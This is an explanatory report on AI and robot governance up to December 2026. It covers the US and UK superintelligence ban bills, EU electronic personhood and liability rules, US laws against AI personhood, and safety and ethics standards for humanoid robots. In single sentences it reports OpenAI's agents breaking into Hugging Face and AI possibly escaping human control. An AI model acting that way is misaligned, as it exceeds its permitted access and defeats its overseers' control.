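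A ban would also forgo any benefits of superintelligence, which could include cures for diseases. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. Sobel told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits, but that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool. These replies are reasonable if narrower systems can deliver most of the benefits, but they will be less convincing to people who expect the largest gains to come from superintelligence itself. Some people who build AI would accept the loss. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

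A ban has option value because it keeps open the choice of building superintelligence later. But both bills make the ban permanent, and the American bill's temporary pause covers only less capable systems. A ban that expired unless legislators renewed it after studying new safety research would preserve the choice more clearly. Supporters of a permanent ban could object that companies would prepare to start building on the day it expired.

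The hardest objection to answer is that development would move abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump describes AI as a race with China in which "whoever wins" takes everything. A unilateral pause longer than the American lead would let a Chinese developer get ahead, unless China paused too. The sponsors respond by pairing the ban with diplomacy and export controls, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping. Casar also replied that no other industry gets to decide how much risk the public should bear. That is a fair criticism of voluntary commitments, but it leaves open what legislators should do if other countries keep building.

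Britain has less influence on where companies build AI. The draft applies only if a substantial part of the work is done in the United Kingdom, so it would bind Google DeepMind's researchers in London but not an American company working entirely in California. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, warned in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. The May draft gives foreign developers little reason to withdraw ordinary products, since it exempts work done wholly abroad. They might still withdraw them if they feared that a court would count their best model as superintelligence.

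Sobel argues that his bill would force the government to confront the danger, and that delaying international talks makes it more likely that AI will escape human control. ControlAI's draft would require Britain to hold or help hold a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year. It would also require emergency plans within six months of becoming law, and an exercise at least every six months after the first plans appear. These duties would be useful even if no other country adopted a ban, and Parliament could pass them separately.

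### Where the bills stand, and what governments propose instead

Neither bill was close to becoming law in December 2026. Cappelletti reported that the American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and no vote on it is known. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

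Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law but provides little parliamentary time to pass it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government refused. Parliament had scheduled the next debate for 13 November, and the bill is not known to have advanced since.

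*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), published when Sobel introduced the bill, reported that the government had left room for narrower action on threats to national security. In October the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The power doesn't depend on a definition of superintelligence, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that refused to cooperate, unless the company had staff, property or customers in Britain.

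Burnham's main proposal is international. On 30 November he warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. This is the development that Sobel's bill would make a crime, but Burnham did not propose to prohibit it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies:

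1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third aims resemble the disclosure laws in California and New York, with outside checks added. Governments could pursue them now without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive. The first aim is more demanding because nobody knows how to guarantee it for a system far more capable than people. Taken literally, it would rule out building a superintelligence until somebody knew how. The government has not said whether it intends this, or what should happen to a developer that cannot meet the standard. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish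 proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and these should show how much the first aim would require.

The United States may not agree to a compact, since Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, which would not be bound by a compact it didn't join.

Guterres has also asked for rules that stop short of a ban. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing system and basic oversight requirements.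 He also wants governments to share information about serious incidents and near misses. After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, a binding treaty within a year looks very unlikely. Shared tests and incident reports are more realistic, because countries that already collect such information could begin exchanging it while others still negotiate.

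## Ethics codes and legal status for future robots

Before the superintelligence bills, which are meant to stop a machine from being built, South Korea and the European Parliament prepared for robots they expected to welcome. South Korea planned a code of ethics for people and robots living together, and the Parliament considered having robots pay for the damage they cause.

### South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter

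In March 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it would write a Robot Ethics Charter. McGee, in *A Robot Code of Ethics*, quotes Park Hye-Young of the ministry's robot team, who hoped that every home in the country would have a robot by 2020, perhaps as early as 2015, and expected the machines to acquire "strong intelligence". Experts also anticipated a robot doctor in 2018 that could perform surgery (Reuters, *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots*, 2007). The forecasts were bold, since the household robots then on the world market were "just cleaning machines" (Journal of Korean Electronics, *Robot Ethics Charter Due*, 2007).

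Accounts of who drafted the charter differ. In March, BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007) described a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. In May, Reuters reported a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists. The team may have grown, or the two outlets may have counted different groups.

Korea's robot ethics charter was to set standards for makers and users, and ethical rules for engineers to program into robots. It would protect the data that robots collect and make each machine traceable to its source (The Kurzweil Library's *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007)). TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) reports that it would include standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. The drafters also wanted to protect robots from abuse by people.

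Reporters expected the charter to follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Asimov invented the laws for his fiction, and many of his stories are about how they go wrong. Military robots were to have separate rules. South Korea had unveiled an armed sentry robot for its northern border the year before.

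The ministry planned to publish the charter online in June 2007 and print it in elementary school textbooks, but the government never formally adopted it. Some scholars tried to revive it with a revised version in 2018. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI policy, found that the charter was still a draft with no formal plan for adoption.

Korean law does provide for the charter. The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) defines it as a code of conduct for people who develop, make or use intelligent robots, and says the government "may" enact it. The government must also cover the charter's practice in its five-year plans for the industry. The act's decree, as listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2024), includes a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee and an article on the charter's content. These provisions and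 the power to enact the charter outlasted the original forecasts. The act was due to expire in 2018, but legislators extended it to June 2028. The article on the charter remained after an amendment in October 2025, and the charter is not known to have been adopted since.

Park and colleagues suggest that the charter languished because few people met robots in daily life. Even in 2022, service robots made up only about a quarter of South Korean robot sales by value, and the rest were industrial. Public attention also moved to AI software, especially after the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016.

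The first failure of AI governance that Korean authorities punished involved a chatbot rather than a robot. Lee Luda, released in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, made discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal data. The privacy regulator fined its developer, ScatterLab, for training the chatbot on private conversations without proper consent. The concern about data in the charter was justified, but the regulator could already act under an existing data protection law.

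Rules for robots came later and were much narrower. An amendment in force since November 2023 sets operating conditions for outdoor robots that make deliveries or patrol, according to Digital Policy Alert. The version of the act listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) includes safety certification for these robots and a duty to buy insurance. These rules are roughly what a manager at the robot makers' association had asked for in 2007, which was practical guidelines instead of a broad, non-binding declaration. South Korea also passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect in January 2026.

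The early work was of some use, because legislators could add the delivery robot rules to the 2008 act. It probably did little harm, since the code was never adopted and so restrained nobody. A student interviewed by Reuters had feared that restraints written before advanced robots existed would slow their development, but by 2022 South Korea was the world's fourth-largest market for new industrial robots. The legal scholar Ian Kerr doubted from the start that the charter would live up to its publicity and thought the Korean plan had little to do with machine intelligence. Park and colleagues partly support his view, as they found that the government hoped an ethical foundation would help the industry grow.

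By December 2026, the household robot in the forecast had still not arrived. Many homes had a robot vacuum cleaner, which arguably meets the act's broad definition of an intelligent robot, but few had a machine that could do general housework. Machines had become far more intelligent, but mostly as software on phones and computers, and a code written for household robots suited that software poorly.

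### Electronic persons and the liability gap

Ten years after the Korean announcement, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a new legal status for robots. The request is in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution written by Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg.

The problem was how an injured person could get compensation if a robot's own decision caused the injury. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, the victim had to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and that the defect caused the damage. Ordinary negligence law applied only if somebody could have foreseen and avoided the harm. Members of the European Parliament worried that neither might cover harm caused by a robot that learned after it was sold. For example, a care robot might work perfectly when sold, learn over a year in one household to move faster, and then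 knock over an elderly visitor. The maker could argue that the robot had no defect when it left the factory, and the owner could argue that nobody could have predicted the change.

The Parliament listed possible remedies for the Commission to study. The law could require owners or makers to buy insurance, as it does for car owners, with a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered. People who paid into a fund might have their own liability limited. "In the long run", the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The status could also apply where robots dealt independently with third parties, for example by negotiating a contract. Members agreed that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

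An electronic person would have been a legal person, like a company, so it could owe money and a court could order it to pay. The resolution does not explain how it would own property, but its proposals for funds suggest how this might work. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, where anyone who dealt with the robot could look up its fund, the contributors, and the limits of its liability for property damage. The contributors could pay once, when the robot went on sale, or regularly during its life. After an accident, the victim would claim against the robot, and the fund would pay.

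How much a victim recovers depends heavily on whether each robot has its own compensation fund or shares one. If a robot with its own €20,000 fund causes a fire that does €400,000 of damage, and nobody else is liable, the homeowner recovers 5% of the loss. If 10,000 robots each bring in €100 a year for a shared fund, it collects €1 million a year, enough to pay for two such fires in full. But a shared fund is a form of insurance, and it works just as well if the robots are not legal persons. Legal personality would add more in contracts, because a robot would need some legal standing to make agreements that bind it.

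The Parliament did not want injured people to receive less compensation just because a machine had hurt them, so someone would have to cover the shortfall when a robot's fund ran out. The resolution does not specify who would do so.

Besides electronic persons, the Parliament's long document called for an EU agency for robotics and AI, a register of advanced robots, "black boxes" to record what robots did and why, and a voluntary code of conduct for engineers. Surgeons would keep the final decision over surgical robots. Members treated Asimov's laws as directed at designers and operators, since nobody can convert the laws into machine code. This approach was more realistic than that of the Korean reports of 2007. Members also asked that people always be able to put an AI system's computations into a form they can understand, which was less realistic, as researchers still could not fully do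 this for large language models in December 2026. Members rejected a proposed tax on robots, and Insurance Journal (2017) reports that Delvaux was disappointed that they refused to consider possible job losses.

Sources differ on the final vote on 16 February 2017. The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions, and Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, repeats these figures. Parliament's official minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list every member by name and give 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. This roll call is the better evidence, and news reports from the time agree with it. Most of the Liberal group voted against.

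The vote created no law. The Commission could refuse to follow the Parliament's recommendations but had to give reasons (EU Reporter, 2017).

### The open letter and the replies

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics asked the Commission in an open letter to reject electronic personality. They thought it was wrong to assume that victims could not prove who was liable. They also thought the Parliament, influenced by science fiction and sensational announcements, had greatly overestimated what even the best robots could do. Some months before the letter, Saudi Arabia had said it was giving citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot with very limited abilities.

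They also argued that no existing model of legal personality suited a robot. If it had the status of a human being, it could claim human rights, such as the rights to dignity and pay. A company has people who direct and represent it, and a robot might not. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, would still need a human trustee.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who signed the letter, added that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. Members of a parliamentary committee made the proposal, so his account of the motive is open to doubt, but the incentive he described is real. Suppose the 10,000 robots in the earlier example cause two €400,000 fires a year, and a safer design would prevent one of them for €30 per robot per year. The design would save €40 per robot in damage, so a maker that had to pay for the fires would adopt it. A maker that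 owed only a flat €100 contribution would save nothing by switching and would probably keep the old design.

Defenders of the idea had answers to some of these objections. Delvaux's committee had compared the status to that of a company, which can sue and be sued without having human dignity, so the objection about human rights was largely to something the Parliament had not proposed. Legal systems already treat some things as parties without treating them as human. In maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself, have it seized, and be paid from its sale. To keep makers from escaping liability, a fund could charge more to those with bad safety records, or the law could let victims sue the maker as well as the robot.

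The last reply is also the weakest part of the defence. Victims gain little from being able to sue the robot too if the maker remains fully liable. If the maker is not fully liable, the robot's fund in effect caps what they can recover. A group of experts appointed by the Commission similarly found in 2019 that electronic personality was unnecessary for liability, because existing people and companies could answer for the harm. They thought that if robots were given personality, courts would spend their time trying to find somebody with money behind the electronic person, as they sometimes do with companies.

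After the letter, Delvaux said she was unsure whether legal personality was a good idea, but was convinced that existing law would be inadequate for machines that learn. Her argument about existing law was the stronger part of her case, and the EU eventually acted on it.

### What the EU did instead

In October 2020 the European Parliament accepted that AI systems did not need legal personality, less than four years after asking the Commission to consider the idea. The reversal was easy because no robot had been given legal personality, so there were no funds to wind up or contracts to undo.

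The EU then changed the rules for manufacturers with its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, which treats software, including AI, as a product. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of the care robot in the example could no longer rely simply on the robot having worked well when it was sold.

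The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A victim with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Where no company can pay, member states may use compensation schemes similar to the fund the Parliament proposed in 2017, but without giving robots legal status as electronic persons.

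Some of the gap remains. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, unless a member state has removed this defence. This defence could matter most for the unprecedented machines that worried the Parliament. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help someone unfairly refused a job by an AI system.

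In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have made companies disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who blame a careless user or operator therefore still depend mostly on national law, which varies by country.

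Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date. Its treatment of learning machines looks sensible but is unproven, because nobody could have tested it in court by the start of December.

The robots debated in 2017 were still largely absent. Humanoid robots had not entered ordinary households in large numbers, and most AI models on sale changed when their developers updated them, with little lasting learning from each customer. Software agents had come closer to making independent decisions, but the Parliament's proposed definition of a smart robot would have excluded them because it required at least some physical body. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, nobody had trouble identifying the company behind them. Identifying who was responsible could become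 a problem if people ran copies of open models anonymously, but it would be no easier to collect damages from an electronic person without a registered owner or a fund.

### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have taken the opposite course and ruled out AI personhood before anybody has created it.

| State | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 law denying personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment | In force |
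| North Dakota | 2023 law excluding a similar list from the legal definition of a person | In force |
| Utah | 2024 law forbidding government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for a longer list, including AI, plants and bodies of water | In force |
| Ohio | House Bill 469, introduced in 2025 | Not known to have passed; lapses at the end of 2026 if it doesn't |

AI was probably not the main concern behind the first three laws. Campaigners elsewhere had won legal rights for rivers and were seeking them for animals, and some in Utah wanted them for the Great Salt Lake. Legislators who opposed these efforts added AI to the list of things that could not be legal persons. The laws settle very little about liability because they don't specify who pays for damage.

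Ohio's bill, which deals with AI in more detail, would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid them to marry, own property or manage a company. Owners and users would generally be responsible for harm, and developers could be liable for defective designs. These liability rules would directly address Sharkey's worry about manufacturers. The declaration about sentience is harder to justify than the liability rules, because legislators can't decide whether a future machine has experiences.

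A law denying legal personhood to AI systems does little harm while none has a serious claim to it, and an ordinary statute can repeal it. Creating electronic persons would be harder to reverse, because companies would arrange their contracts and insurance around them. Denying personhood therefore keeps more options open than creating it, although a state that does neither also keeps its options open. Courts have so far been able to decide cases without such laws. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law, because Congress had used the word "individual", which ordinarily means a human being.

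Denying AI systems legal personhood may also fail to keep them from controlling companies, as supporters of denial fear they will. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that under some states' company laws a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the program in control. Other scholars doubt that courts would allow this. If courts did, the laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah would probably not prevent it, because the legal person would be the company. Ohio's ban on AI managers addresses the problem much more directly, and a legislature could adopt it without deciding what AI systems are.

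## Safety and conduct rules for humanoid robots

Humanoid robots can fall on people, film bedrooms and encourage lonely people to depend on them, and laws about legal status don't prevent these harms. In the second half of 2026, authorities in China and the United States worked on such problems, and a new EU law on machinery was about to apply to humanoids too. Unlike superintelligence, humanoids already exist, and factories make them in large numbers. But very few people live with one, so rules for the home are still based mostly on prediction.

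### What humanoids could do in late 2026

China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expected to make more than 100,000 over the whole year, according to AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026). This is a fairly weak source because it is an automated news summary. AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reported in July that most humanoids worked in confined industrial spaces such as car factories and warehouses.

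In such places a robot can repeat one narrow job all day, whereas housework involves many different steps. If a chore takes 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 96% of the time, it completes the chore without a mistake only 44% of the time. A robot that detects its mistakes and tries again would do better.

A robot's athletic feats are a poor guide to its usefulness. A humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Barez (2026) notes in *AI robots can go rogue* that the robot followed a pre-mapped route in its own lane, with a support crew behind it.

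China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, give a better idea of ordinary performance. A robot must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm, and 85% for fragile or easily deformed objects. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still fail to pick up about one wine glass in seven. In *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), E Lei, whose centre led the drafting of the section on movement, told Beijing Daily that humanoids might spread quickly in some settings between 2028 and 2030.

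By August 2026, people in San Francisco could hire humanoids to clean their homes. A general household robot would also have to cook, do the laundry and be safe around a toddler, in homes it had never seen and with no technician nearby. As of December 2026, no humanoid was known to do all this.

### Why an emergency stop can make things worse

Engineers usually make an industrial robot safe by cutting its power. When somebody presses the emergency stop on an arm bolted to the floor, the brakes lock and the arm stays where it is. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains why this fails for a 150-pound (68 kg) humanoid. The robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so without power it falls, and the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

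A speed limit makes collisions with such a robot gentler but does very little about its falls. Walking at 0.5 metres per second, the highest speed that the new Chinese standards suggest near people, the robot has about 8.5 joules of kinetic energy. If somebody cuts the power and its centre of mass drops 85 centimetres, the fall releases about 570 joules, more than 60 times as much.

The American company Agility Robotics keeps the motors of its humanoid, Digit, running during an emergency stop until the robot has come to rest, which is called a category 1 stop (Heise, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). The company's newest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Kneeling shortens the distance the robot can fall, but it takes power and working joints, so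 this method can't help if the battery fails or a knee motor breaks.

### The unfinished ISO standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The definition depends on how a robot balances rather than on its shape, so it includes four-legged robots but probably not a humanoid upper body on a base with enough wheels to stand by itself.

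The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA lists several requirements in older standards that are hard to apply to humanoids, including stability in all circumstances, a worst-case stopping distance and a safe condition after a loss of power. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, explains that the drafters want to define safe outcomes and let makers choose the methods. For example, the standard might require that a robot losing its balance does not hit anybody. A maker could meet that requirement by having the robot kneel or by keeping people out of its reach.

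This approach suits a technology that is still changing, but the standard will need tests that let an inspector measure whether a robot is safe. Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. The text was a committee draft in 2026, with a wider ISO vote still to come, and Fraunhofer IPA expects publication in 2028.

Even then, ISO 25785-1 will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For homes, ISO is revising its 2014 standard on personal care robots, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the new version as a final draft awaiting approval. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the update covers hazards and risk assessment but has no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. The objection about enforcement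 is a little unfair to ISO, because enforcement is a job for governments. The lack of limits and test methods is more serious, because a maker could follow the standard and still not know whether its robot was safe enough.

### Four rules compared

| Rule | Hazard | Main duty | Who must comply | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Injury, including from behaviour that develops after sale | Assess and reduce risks before sale | Mainly manufacturers | Adopted in 2023; applies from 20 January 2027 |
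| San Mateo County resolution | Battery fires, robots out of control, lost jobs | Get a permit, provide an emergency stop | Businesses that use commercial humanoids | Approved on 11 August 2026; detailed rules still needed |
| US restriction on foreign-made robots | Spying, remote takeover, reliance on foreign suppliers | Keep new foreign-made models off the market unless approved | Makers and importers | In force since 28 July 2026 |
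| Chinese ethics standard | Emotional dependence, loss of privacy | Identify the robot, ask for consent, provide an off switch for emotional mode | Developers, makers, operators and recyclers | Proposed on 2 December 2026; no final text |

### The EU law that arrives before its standard

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) considers the regulation's treatment of robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" a central feature. Manufacturers of machines designed to change their own behaviour must include the foreseeable hazards of those changes in their risk assessments. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must also record its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

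One example from the debate on electronic persons is a care robot that learns to move faster and knocks over a visitor. The EU's new liability rules help the visitor claim compensation afterwards. Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker should have foreseen the change and limited the robot's speed before selling it. If a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people and making the robot kneel, an independent body must also assess the system before sale.

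The regulation does not define "self-evolving", however. The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning in the customer's home. It is less clear whether it covers a robot whose maker trained it by machine learning and then froze its software before sale, which could describe many humanoids.

A machine that follows an official European standard is normally presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that work to turn ISO 25785-1 into such a standard began in March 2026. But Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that none of five relevant ISO texts had been published. If ISO 25785-1 comes out in 2028, the law will have applied for at least 11 months without it.

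Makers can still sell humanoids during that time, but they have to build the safety case themselves:

1. Decide where the robot will work, what it will do and who will be near it. The same humanoid may fall under different standards in a factory and in a hotel.
2. List the hazards, including falls, foreseeable misuse and anything the robot may learn to do.
3. Reduce each hazard by changing the design if possible, then by adding protective devices, and only then by warning the user.
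4. Borrow from existing standards. Fraunhofer IPA stresses that the maker must give a traceable justification for its choices.
5. Test the robot, document the results, get an independent assessment if the law requires one, and sign a declaration that the machine complies.

At present, the simplest way to protect people from a falling robot is a fence set far enough back that the robot can't reach anyone if it topples. This would satisfy the law in a warehouse but would be useless in a kitchen.

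The regulation works fairly well for machines its drafters never saw, because its duties cover hazards in general rather than a particular design. This generality also creates uncertainty, since two makers may reach different conclusions about the same risk. A large company can more easily afford the engineers and lawyers to defend its conclusion.

### San Mateo County's permits

San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, has a narrower plan. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026), its supervisors unanimously backed permits for commercial humanoids, emergency "kill switches", fire safety measures and job-loss tracking. Fees could pay for special firefighting equipment. Supervisor Ray Mueller, who proposed the resolution, wanted a framework in place quickly "so it doesn't get out of control".

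Mueller's evidence about fire comes from e-bikes, laptops and cars with lithium-ion batteries. Using it to regulate a new machine is sensible, since the batteries burn the same way whatever they power. But a rule limited to humanoids is oddly narrow, because a wheeled delivery robot with the same battery is just as likely to catch fire.

If the county requires a kill switch that only cuts the power, it could make a balancing robot more dangerous to people nearby. The county could avoid this by requiring the robot to move to a safe position before it switches off, with a separate plan for total power failure. The supervisors can still specify this, because a resolution generally states an intention and the county would need more detailed rules to enforce it.

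Holly Elmore of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, welcomed the resolution but doubted that anyone could anticipate enough of what might go wrong. Permits would partly address that doubt, because the county would know where the robots were and could change their permit conditions after an accident.

### The American restriction on foreign-made robots

Of the four rules, only the US federal one was already keeping robots off the market in December 2026, and it addresses national security rather than falls. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 28 July the commission added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to the list of equipment that cannot get it. National security agencies had warned that such robots could collect data on Americans, that attackers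 could take them over remotely, and that relying on them made supply chains vulnerable (FCC, 2026). Companies may still sell models that already had authorisation, and the rule does not restrict what the federal government buys.

Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes a rule that covers humanoids as well as warehouse vehicles, four-legged robots and household robots over 4.4 pounds, but not industrial robots fixed in place. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries do not count toward the American share. A humanoid assembled in Ohio from $20,000 worth of parts, $12,000 worth of them American, would therefore count as foreign-made, because its American share is only 60%.

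Makers can apply to the Pentagon for an exception until 1 January 2028. They must state how many people they will hire, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest in the United States, which suggests that the government also wants to build up an American industry.

The fear of spying has some basis, since a security flaw in 2026 exposed camera feeds and indoor maps from thousands of household robots. But a robot made in the United States could have the same flaw, and the restriction would not stop its sale. A security test for every robot would address this risk more directly, though it would not reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

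The restriction could even have made existing robots less safe, because the commission's ordinary rules would have blocked security patches for foreign models already on sale. Officials waived the ban on such updates until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver does not cover hardware changes, so a maker might be unable to fix a weak knee joint in a model it already sells.

### China's ethics standard

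The Chinese proposal covers robots' effects on people's feelings and privacy. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports a warning from China's industry ministry that "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens human dignity. A humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot while it is switched on. It would need the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and one touch would turn off its emotional mode. Makers could not design it to encourage emotional dependence.

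Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) adds duties that apply throughout a robot's life, including automatic privacy protection in intimate settings, encryption of biometric data, deletion of data within set periods and permanent erasure when the robot is scrapped. Each robot would also carry a unique, unalterable code so that investigators could trace it to whoever was responsible. South Korea's unadopted charter of 2007 had similar aims for data and traceability.

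The ministry asked for comments from 3 to 9 December on its plan to write this standard and eight others, mostly on technical safety and data. According to AiSeek, each is scheduled to take 18 months, which would mean finishing in mid-2028. Unlike the Korean charter, this standard is meant to be mandatory. China's science ministry had already issued ethics guidelines for robot research on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for visible markers that identify a robot, a way for people to take over or stop it, and protection against emotional manipulation of children, older people and people with disabilities.

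The off switch can work as intended only if a robot's emotional behaviour is a separate function. If a language model runs the conversation, warmth is part of how it talks, and a person may grow attached to a robot that is merely polite and always there. Inspectors can test a switch much more easily than they can judge whether a robot encourages dependence. The consent rule is hard to apply in care work, because a robot may need to wash a patient with dementia who cannot give meaningful consent. The final text would have to specify who may agree on the patient's behalf.

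By December 2026, few people had lived with a humanoid robot long enough to become attached to it, but many already talked to chatbots for company. Research on those users could offer evidence about emotional dependence before the standard is finished, although a robot that can hug people may affect them in ways a chatbot does not.

### When makers help write the rules

Three Chinese humanoid makers, UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, are helping to draft the ethics standard. It makes sense to include them because they know which data their robots store, how quickly a robot can respond to a command, and which requirements are physically impossible to meet. Without such advice, officials might well require a kill switch that makes robots fall over. E Lei says that the figures in the first six Chinese standards came out of repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users.

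Makers also have an interest in limits that their own products already meet. The first six standards require a humanoid to reach a walking speed of at least one metre per second on flat ground. A robot from E Lei's centre, which led the drafting of that part, has run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, more than 11 times as fast. E Lei calls the figures minimums, and low minimums do let small companies in. The conflict of interest is sharper in the ethics standard. A company that sells companionship earns more if customers become attached to its robot. The proposal forbids only "excessive" emotional companionship, so its effect on these companies will depend on who defines "excessive".

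Western makers also help write the standards. Employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility were among the leaders of the American delegation working on ISO 25785-1, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025). Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* rightly argues that shared standards are better than each company's private practices because they draw on experience from across the industry. But Agility's chief executive has also urged American policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding regulation, Le Fil Robotique reports.

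The makers' expertise is most useful for technical questions, such as how to test a stop or erase a robot's memory. It gives them no special authority to decide how much attachment is too much. Doctors, carers and the people who will live with the robots should have at least as much influence on that question, and seven days of public comment gives them very little time to be heard. If the finished standard forces the three companies to change robots they already sell, that will be good evidence that the companies' self-interest did not prevail.

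## Taxes and income support for automation that may come

San Mateo County wants to track the jobs that humanoid robots take over. Officials would then know that people had lost work, but those people would still need an income. Economists, legislators and AI companies have proposed taxes and payments for a much larger version of this problem, in which machines replace workers faster than they can change jobs.

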